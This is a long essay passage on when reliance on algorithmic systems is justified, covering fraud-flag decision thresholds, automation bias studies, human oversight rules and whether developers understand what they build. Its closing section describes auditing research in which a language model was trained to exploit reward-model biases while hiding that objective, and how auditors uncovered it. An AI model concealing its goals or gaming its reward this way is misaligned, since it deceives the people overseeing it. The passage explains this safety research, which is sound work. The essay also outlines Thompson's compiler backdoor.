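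Some of those extra cancers may have been harmless. Finding harmless tumours raises measured sensitivity just as finding dangerous ones does, so overtreatment remains a worry. But overdiagnosis probably does not explain the whole gain, because the gain appeared for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

This evidence justifies a Swedish clinic in using the same system in the same way. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not support letting the software read scans alone. It gives only limited support for using a different product or a later version.

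### Understanding how it works

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks a good record is not enough to justify relying on a model for high-stakes decisions. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues for models whose workings a person can follow. Many developers build an opaque model and a second one to explain it. Rudin objects that the second model must sometimes disagree with the first, because if it always agreed, nobody would need the first. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases misleads people in the other 10%, and they can't tell which cases those are.

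Rudin argues that with structured data, such as ages and numbers of previous offences, opaque models are often little or no more accurate than simple ones, although greater accuracy is the usual defence of them. She reasons, roughly, that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She compares COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate reoffending, with a short list of rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could see at once if the court had his age wrong, and he could object to the use of his sex.

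Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the other side the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to because it was effective. London adds that medicine's theories of how diseases and treatments work are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, for instance, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, but a randomised trial found that some of the drugs increased deaths. London argues that demanding an explanation can lead to patients' deaths if it makes decisions less accurate.

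Véliz and colleagues doubt the comparison with aspirin because aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. They add that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, whereas how algorithms work "depends on us", since people could build them differently.

A well-known case about pneumonia bears on both positions. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. One of the readable models had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that asthmatics with pneumonia had gone straight to intensive care, which had saved them. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, some would have died. The researchers decided against the neural network because they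 could not tell what similar rules it had learned.

This case supports Rudin's view, since a model that made the mistake would have scored better in tests on the hospital's own past patients. London could reply that the models had accurately predicted deaths under existing care, but nobody had shown that they could accurately decide whom to send home. A trial of that decision would have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients at risk. So reading the model, where possible, can save lives, but the final justification for using it is evidence about the decision it will inform.

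Understanding a system is not enough to justify relying on it. Anyone could understand Robodebt's rule, and the rule was still wrong. Rudin's demand for interpretable models seems easy to meet for benefit claims, where the inputs are incomes and household members, so an agency that buys an opaque system should show how much accuracy it gains. London's case for relying on opaque systems that have proved accurate is much stronger for mammograms, where the inputs are millions of pixels.

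### Taking someone's word for it

An official who uses an automated decision system has usually not run a trial of it or read its code, so she relies on what others tell her. In *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020), the statistician David Spiegelhalter distinguishes trust in claims made about an algorithm, such as a developer's figure for its accuracy, from trust in claims that come from the algorithm, such as a score for a particular person.

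An official can believe an honest developer and still misread a system's output. The developer of the benefit screener could truthfully report 94.9% accuracy even though only 27% of the screener's flags are right. If the screener flags every claim that scores above 0.7, those scores can't be probabilities of fraud, because at least 70% of the flagged claims would then be fraudulent. An official who reads a score of 0.83 as an 83% chance of fraud would therefore be badly mistaken.

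Spiegelhalter proposes judging claims about an algorithm in four phases modelled on drug testing. Developers first measure performance on stored cases, then compare the system with human experts under laboratory conditions. The third phase is controlled trials of its effect in the field, and the fourth is monitoring in routine use. A vendor who says a system "has been tested" might mean any of these phases, and often means only the test on stored cases.

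Even proof does not remove the need to take someone's word. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". Still, anyone with enough computing power can rerun a Lean check, which an official can't do with a vendor's private test. Xena's author, for example, could not compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.

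A certification seal or a person's assurance justifies relying on a system only if a worse system would not have received it. The person must also be in a position to know how reliable the system is. The Post Office kept vouching for Horizon as evidence of faults accumulated, so its assurances gave little reason to rely on the system.

### When a flag is enough to act on

Suppose the official accepts that a flag means a 27% chance of fraud. What she may do about it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Decision theorists calculate the expected loss by multiplying the harm of each possible mistake by its probability and adding up the results. An agency should rely on a system if doing so gives a lower expected loss than the best available alternative.

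For a single claim, let p be the probability of fraud, M the loss from leaving a fraud alone, and W the loss from acting against an honest person. Acting is better than doing nothing when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + M)

Suppose an undetected fraud does 20 units of harm, asking an honest claimant for payslips does 1, and stopping an honest household's rent money does 100, because some of these households will fall into arrears and lose their homes. Asking is then justified when the probability of fraud is above 1/21, or about 5%, and stopping payment is justified when it is above 100/120, or about 83%. A flagged claim has a 27% chance of being fraudulent, which is high enough to justify asking for payslips but far too low to justify stopping payment. Over the 100,000 claims, if every inquiry uncovers any fraud present and staff time is free, the totals are as follows.

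| Policy | Total loss |
| --- | --- |
| Leave every claim alone | 40,000 |
| Ask every claimant for payslips | 98,000 |
| Ask only flagged claimants | 8,900 |
| Stop payment to flagged claimants | 494,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the ranking is fairly robust to changes in them. Stopping payment would be better than doing nothing only if cutting off an honest household did less than about 37% as much harm as an undetected fraud, and even then asking would be better.

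Some claimants won't reply to the letter. Their silence makes fraud more likely but doesn't prove it, though agencies are tempted to treat it as proof. Suppose 60% of the fraudulent claimants on the flagged list don't reply, along with 20% of the honest ones, who may be ill or have moved. That makes 1,080 silent fraudsters and 980 silent honest people, so silence raises the chance of fraud to 52%, still well short of the 83% threshold. To reach it, the new evidence would have to be about 14 times as common among the fraudulent as among the honest.

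All this depends on whose losses are counted. An agency that considered only its own budget might count a wrongly stopped payment as a saving, and by the same formula, it should then stop every payment.

### Reasons and appeal

Even an agency that counted everyone's losses fairly would sometimes cut off an honest family. It could tell the family that the policy does less harm overall than any alternative. If that were true, the family could still reasonably feel that the agency had not answered them.

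Danielle Citron, a law professor, set out the legal side of this complaint in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law generally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the state takes away their benefits, and Citron argued that automation was weakening both. Programmers in Colorado had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, in effect making new law that no legislator had approved. Notices often did not explain the decision, and hearing officers tended to defer to the computer. Citron wanted systems to record which rules they had applied in each case, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on the output.

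The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right to an explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People have a strong interest in being able to look after themselves within the institutions that govern their lives. To do so, they need to know the rules in advance so they can plan, and how the rules were applied to them so they can contest mistakes. They can do neither without explanations, so institutions owe them explanations. On this view, a claimant has a grievance if the agency refuses to explain its decision, even if the decision was correct.

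The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that the duty to explain is also owed to the wider public. Those who exercise power must have the right to use it and must follow proper procedures, and citizens can't judge whether either condition is met if how decisions are made is hidden from them. This explains why people who never apply for benefits may still demand to know how the agency decides, which Vredenburgh's argument leaves out.

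A claimant mainly needs the agency's reasons, meaning the rule and the facts it applied. She can contest those without knowing what an official was thinking, which answers the objection that human officials are opaque too and may give rationalisations as reasons. Whether people who know the rules will game them depends on the rule. If undeclared income triggers a flag, people can avoid it by declaring the income, which is what the agency wants. If an odd spelling on the form triggers it, a fraudster can fix the spelling, but the rule also put honest claimants at risk for no good reason.

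London's worry about accuracy is stronger. A patient may well prefer a more accurate diagnosis to a better explanation. But the patient and the clinic want the same thing, and she can refuse the treatment. A benefits agency's interests may conflict with a claimant's, and the claimant can't refuse to have her benefits cut off. The case for giving reasons is therefore stronger for penalties than for diagnoses, and strongest when the person can't opt out.

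An explanation need not expose the whole model. In 2025 the European Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data was used in the assessment, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. That would help her correct an error, but it would not show whether the rule was fair.

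Appeals also help only people with the time and confidence to use them. If the agency stopped payment on all 6,700 flagged claims, and half of the honest claimants appealed and won, 2,450 honest households would still be left without payment. The right to appeal therefore doesn't justify punishing people when there is only a 27% chance that a flag is correct. Appeals do give the agency a steady supply of cases in which someone outside the system has shown that a flag was wrong, which it would otherwise lack.

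## How people's trust compares with system performance

An official may know that only 27% of her system's flags are correct and still stop most of the payments it flags. Or she may have seen so many false alarms that she no longer looks at the flags. Psychologists have studied both habits for decades, mostly by giving people a machine's advice and recording when they follow it.

### Measuring reliance

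Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines reliance as appropriate when a person can tell good advice from bad and acts accordingly.

People may agree with a system because they reached the same answer on their own, so how often they agree does not show whether they rely on it. Most of the experiments therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can be inferred only when the first decision differs from the advice.

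Suppose an official judges 100 claims as honest or fraudulent, sees what the system advises, and decides again.

| Her first judgement | The advice | Claims | What she does | Finally right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 58 | Keeps her answer | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Keeps her answer in 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | Changes her answer in 14 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

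In this invented example, the official alone is right 70 times, the system alone 80 times, and the two together 78 times. The advice helped her, but she would have done better by accepting all of it. She rightly overrode the system six times and wrongly overrode it eight times, and 80 + 6 − 8 = 78. A person improves on a system only if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones. If the official could always tell whether she or the system was right, she would be right 92 times.

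### Automation bias

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had failed and the crew did not step in, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore the base rate when setting an alarm's threshold. The benefit screener would be a good candidate for disuse, because nearly three in four of its flags are false.

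The best-known experiment on automation bias, run by the psychologist Linda Skitka with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, used a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students had to keep a moving target centred while pressing buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

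Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They guessed that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, below the true 94%, so underestimating a machine's accuracy does not protect people from following its mistakes.

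Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for students without it. Someone who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own vigilance added only about one correct response per 100. The aid was a net benefit if all events matter equally, but it was dangerous if the events it missed are the kind that cause crashes.

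### Aversion and appreciation

Other experiments seemed to show the opposite problem. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to use application files to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. In the first study, participants made 15 forecasts, saw the model's forecasts, did both or did neither. Those who made or saw forecasts learned the true result after each one. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own estimates or the model's.

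The model's average error was about 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants. But people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Watching a human forecaster make larger errors did not discourage people from choosing the human in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who forgives herself for picking a slow route but gives up on her satnav when it does the same.

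Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice. Their measure, weight on advice, is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, read that the answer might be 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half thought the figure came from an algorithm, and gave it a weight of 0.45. The others thought it came from other people and gave it 0.30. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the result of a similar experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

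Both groups gave the advice too little weight. It was really the average of 415 guesses, and the true answer was 164 pounds, so nearly everyone would have done better to adopt it in full. People can rely on algorithms too little even when they prefer them to other people. In a later experiment, professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

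The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that most people in Dietvorst's control groups, where nobody had seen the model make a mistake, chose the model. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes either. Their preference for the algorithm was also weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than a stranger's.

Trust also depends on the kind of task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and otherwise preferred humans by 0.50. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of hiring, where a recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal and an applicant may see it as very personal. An official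 and a claimant could easily disagree about benefit screening in the same way. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled consumer studies and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21, which they thought often reflected how researchers had set up the comparison.

The same person can also show both aversion and automation bias. Dietvorst's participants were choosing whether to use a model at all, while Skitka's students were busy with another task and had a machine's instructions on what to press. An official might vote against buying a screening system but, once it is installed, approve its flags at one a minute.

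### People and systems together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The invented official above, who scored 78 with advice from a system that scored 80 alone, fits this pattern.

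Results varied widely around the average. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team used the same design to test several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Another, simpler reason is that people have fewer chances to correctly override a more accurate system.

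Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as benefit officials mostly do, showed losses on average. Tasks that involved creating text or images showed a gain of 0.19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These were mainly laboratory tasks, and the AI systems were much weaker than those of 2026. As systems improve, human involvement will probably lower accuracy on more tasks, at least when a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision.

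Combining people and machines in other ways can work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI models made different errors. The researchers pooled separate diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide whether to trust an AI model's diagnosis.

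### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors with access had ignored or failed to draw out most of the help it could give.

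The opposite error appeared in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

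The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors missing out on help rather than from harm caused by wrong advice. A study of mammograms has a similar limitation but found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong on 30% of scans, so these results can't be used to predict how often patients are harmed, but they do show that radiologists can miss many of the software's errors.

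For people without medical training, part of the difficulty is the conversation with the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used any other resource they chose. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o, but licensing exam scores would still have poorly predicted how well these participants did with them.

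### Explanations and confidence scores

There is little evidence that explaining a system's reasons helps people notice when its advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice, but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of explanations across their experiments.

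*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps only if it lets a person check the answer. For example, a seating plan lets someone check that quarrelling guests can be kept apart. But an official who sees a list of the features that most influenced a fraud score may learn that "household size" mattered a great deal and still not know whether the claimant is lying.

Confidence scores have a mixed record. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) says that a simple indicator may help people adjust how much they rely on a system. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average effect, and Raees and Papangelis's review lists uncertainty displays among the measures that made no difference. A score can help only if it is accurate and people know what it measures.

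Making people think first does more to reduce over-reliance. One method, called cognitive forcing, slows a person down, for example by requiring her to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. *Does More Advice Help?* warns that this can also increase under-reliance. In the example of the 100 claims, a measure that led the official to keep three more right answers but also four more wrong ones would make her less accurate.

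### What trust surveys measure

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About 46% were willing to trust AI systems, with 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. People in both groups use many of the same products, so most of that gap probably reflects differences between the people rather than in how well the systems work. The question was also about AI in general, so O'Neill's objection to polls about trust in doctors applies here too.

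People's ratings of their trust in a system are only a rough guide to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' trust ratings with how often they followed the system's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People may also trust an answer because it reads well. DHInsights reports an MIT study in which participants preferred AI-generated medical answers to doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. They did not know the source of each answer.

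### A human in the loop

In every Horizon prosecution, at least one person, and usually several, made the final decision. Deployers often cite the same arrangement to answer worries about a system.

The EU's AI Act turns this reassurance into a legal duty. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

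The final text of the Act says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. Walter (2023) complained that the draft gave no consideration to human error in supervising AI, which is too strong, at least for the final text. But Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and this knowledge helped them little.

Ben Green (2021; final version 2022) examined 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also found that, as a result, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift blame to the human overseers. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

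Green's first claim needs some qualification, since people do catch some errors. In the experiments above, they rejected wrong advice perhaps a third to a half of the time. Defenders of human oversight usually mention training, workload and screen design, and they can fairly say that improving these would raise that figure.

Training helps a little. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much it helped them, if at all. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported in 2000 that people taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid but did not notice more of the events it had missed. Pairs did no better than people working alone. The Act's rule for identification systems may work better because it requires two people to check separately.

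Workload is harder to fix because staff time costs money. Reviewing the 6,700 flags in the benefits example at 20 minutes each would take over 2,200 hours, more than a year's work for one official. Raees and Papangelis note that people over-rely less when getting the right answer is clearly worth the effort. An agency that judges its staff by the number of cases they close rewards them for agreeing with the system.

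The strongest recent evidence concerns design. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models, scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain came partly from relying on the three other models, so it would shrink wherever all the models made the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* tested another approach and found that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its output. This can reduce disuse, but it doesn't help people spot the model's errors.

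If officials reviewed all 6,700 flags, rejecting 40% of the wrong ones and upholding 90% of the right ones, they would stop payment to 2,940 honest households and 1,620 fraudulent ones. Only 36% of the stopped payments would be justified. To reach the 83% required for stopping payment, they would have to reject about 93% of the wrong flags. An agency could test whether its officials come close to that rate by adding claims it knows to be honest to their lists, much as Skitka planted failures in the simulator, and counting how many of these claims they wrongly stop.

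## Whether building a system gives knowledge of it

People who cannot assess a system themselves usually turn to whoever built it. In several Horizon prosecutions the Post Office relied on statements from a Fujitsu engineer, and a benefits official with doubts about a flag might telephone the vendor. Philosophers call the idea behind this habit maker's knowledge. Applied to AI, it gives a short argument:

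1. Whoever makes a thing knows how it works.
2. Developers make AI systems.
3. So developers know how AI systems work.

If building a system gives knowledge of it, an outsider needs only honesty from the developer. This argument has some force, because a developer can usually answer questions about a system that nobody else can. But whether it is sound depends largely on what counts as making a system and what counts as knowing how it works.

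### Vico and Lovelace

The best-known form of the first premise comes from the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico, who argued in 1710 that the true and the made are the same, so knowing a thing fully means having put it together from its elements. He thought that God knows nature because God made it, while people fully know only what they have made themselves, such as geometry. In later work he added history and civil institutions.

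By Vico's strict standard, developers fully know a system only if they built it from elements they understand. A geometer knows a triangle this way because she defines it, so it contains nothing she did not put there. A watchmaker works with brass he did not make, and may not know why a spring weakens in the cold. Developers are still the best source on what they meant a system to do, but it may not do what they intended. Horizon's designers meant it to keep accurate accounts, and it did not always do so.

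Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, brought the idea to computing in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could originate nothing but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She claimed only that programmers must know the series of operations, though people often quote the remark as if it meant that programmers know what their machines will do. She valued the engine because it would produce results they did not already know. For example, astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, but their figures agreed exactly for only 101. A machine that followed the same steps without error could settle the rest.

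Lovelace's most famous example was a table of operations for computing the Bernoulli numbers. The fourth step of the published table has a division upside down, possibly through a printer's error, and a machine that followed it as printed would have produced wrong numbers. So people who know how to order a machine to do something can still give it the wrong orders.

### Wiener against Samuel

The two sides argued directly with each other in the journal *Science* in 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as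 the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener concluded that automation tends to remove from a designer's mind "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He thought people could perhaps eventually understand the elements of any machine's behaviour, but might do so too late to act. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

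Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that September. In passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, except in rare malfunctions. He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused people who shared them of blaming computers for human failings.

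Even if Samuel is right about where a machine's goals come from, we can infer little from that about what its programmer knows. The people who set the rules of chess determined every possible game, but they did not learn by doing so whether White can force a win. Samuel's reply also does not refute Wiener's point about time, because a strict consequence of the rules can still surprise the person who wrote them.

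Samuel's view was more plausible for his own program than for later ones. His program weighed 16 factors at a time, drawn from a list of 38 he had compiled himself. He could not have predicted the weights it would settle on, but he could print them afterwards and see which factors mattered most.

### Programs that many people wrote

The word "whoever" in the first premise is a problem even for systems written entirely by people. Ken Thompson created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) said that Unix had become the work of many people. He had not worked on the mainstream version for many years, so someone asking what Unix did in 1984 could not have assumed that he knew.

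A program of 1,000 modules might be written by 50 engineers, each of whom perfectly understands her own 20. Only 9,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs of modules, about 2%, would have been written by the same engineer. Most pairs never affect each other, but when two modules do so in a way nobody planned, probably no one person understands both.

A company might still collectively know things that no single employee knows. Fujitsu's log of known errors probably held more about Horizon's faults than any one engineer could recall, although it was useful only to people who read it. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that some knowledge of a program never gets written down. He described a group that had to extend a compiler written by another group. The newcomers had the source code, full documentation and advice from the original developers, but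 they kept proposing additions that would have spoiled the design, while the original developers could see simple solutions at once.

Naur's story partly supports the first premise, because the makers knew something that outsiders could not get from the complete code. But that knowledge belonged to the individual makers, and it leaves with them when they change jobs. A vendor that bought a program from another firm, or whose original team has left, may understand the program about as well as Naur's newcomers did.

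### Thompson's compiler

Even someone who wrote a whole program alone and remembers all of it may not know what it does when it runs. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the instructions that the computer carries out. In his lecture, Thompson explained how to hide a back door where nobody reading the source code would find it.

1. He altered the compiler for the C programming language so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would admit him as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could still have seen this.
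2. The C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the old version to compile each new one. Thompson made a second alteration, which caused the compiler to recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new executable.
3. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source.

From then on, compiling clean source code for the compiler would produce a corrupted compiler, which would corrupt the login program. The login program's programmer could honestly vouch for every line of its source code and still be wrong about what the program did.

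Thompson's moral was that people cannot trust code they "did not totally create" themselves. This is consistent with the first premise but makes it nearly useless, since hardly anybody totally creates a program. Programmers rely on other tools and on the processor's microcode, where Thompson thought a well-hidden bug would be almost impossible to detect.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a partial remedy. In the simplest case, someone who suspects a compiler takes its source code and compiles it with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting executable differs from the suspect one, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave as the source code says. The person then uses this new executable to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the final result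 will match it bit for bit. If it contains a trick like Thompson's, the two will differ, unless the second compiler has a matching trick.

Wheeler's 2009 dissertation proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and a small, deliberately corrupted compiler. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. A match also doesn't rule out corrupted hardware.

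The compiler's author needs the test as much as a stranger does, and it works equally well for both. Wheeler thinks the problem was that people had no practical way to verify independently what they were trusting, not that they had to trust one another. No such test exists for a neural network, because no readable source code states the rules it should follow. Retraining a network and getting the same numbers would show that the numbers came from the stated data, but not what they make the network do.

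### Which kinds of opacity developers share

The developers of a neural network choose the data and an objective, a formula that scores the network's outputs. Training then sets the weights, the numbers inside the network. A brewer makes beer in roughly the same way, by choosing the ingredients and temperature and letting yeast ferment them. An experienced brewer can predict a great deal about the beer, but she learns to do this from earlier batches.

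Meta's Llama 3.3 has about 70 billion weights, which anyone can download. Reading them at one per second would take more than 2,200 years and would not explain why the model had given a particular answer. Samuel's 16 factors had names because he had chosen them, but Llama's weights are unnamed, and training the model does not tell Meta's engineers what each one means.

Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). Organisations keep their systems secret, most people cannot read code, and learned systems work at a scale and in a way that does not fit human reasoning. A company's own engineers can see its system despite the secrecy, though they may not have access to components bought from others. They can also read code, but the directors and sales staff who speak for the company often cannot. The opacity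 of the learned model affects everyone, including the people who trained it.

In the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 account, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if a being of her kind could never know them. The first definition fits a large program, which is opaque to each engineer until she reads the others' work. It also fits Thompson's compiler, which was opaque to everyone else without a test like Wheeler's. Nobody has shown that neural networks are essentially opaque to people, and Wiener's "sooner or later" may apply to them too. For now, though, developers' main advantage over outsiders is access, which lets them study a system but not know in advance what they will find.

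### Searching for a hidden objective

Developers of frontier AI study their own models in this way. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company investigated Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals, among other things, before releasing it. The investigation was needed because training a model does not show its developers what its goals are.

It is hard to know how well such investigations work, because nobody knows the right answer to check them against. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a case with a known answer in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models using a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters and has biases of its own. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) that Marks's group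 trained a model to exploit such biases while concealing that it did so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Marks's study also introduced the technique, which later auditors have adopted, of having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another technique in the study was to drop the chat format and have the model continue raw text. Both exploit the fact that a model trained to conceal something in its replies may reveal it in other kinds of writing.

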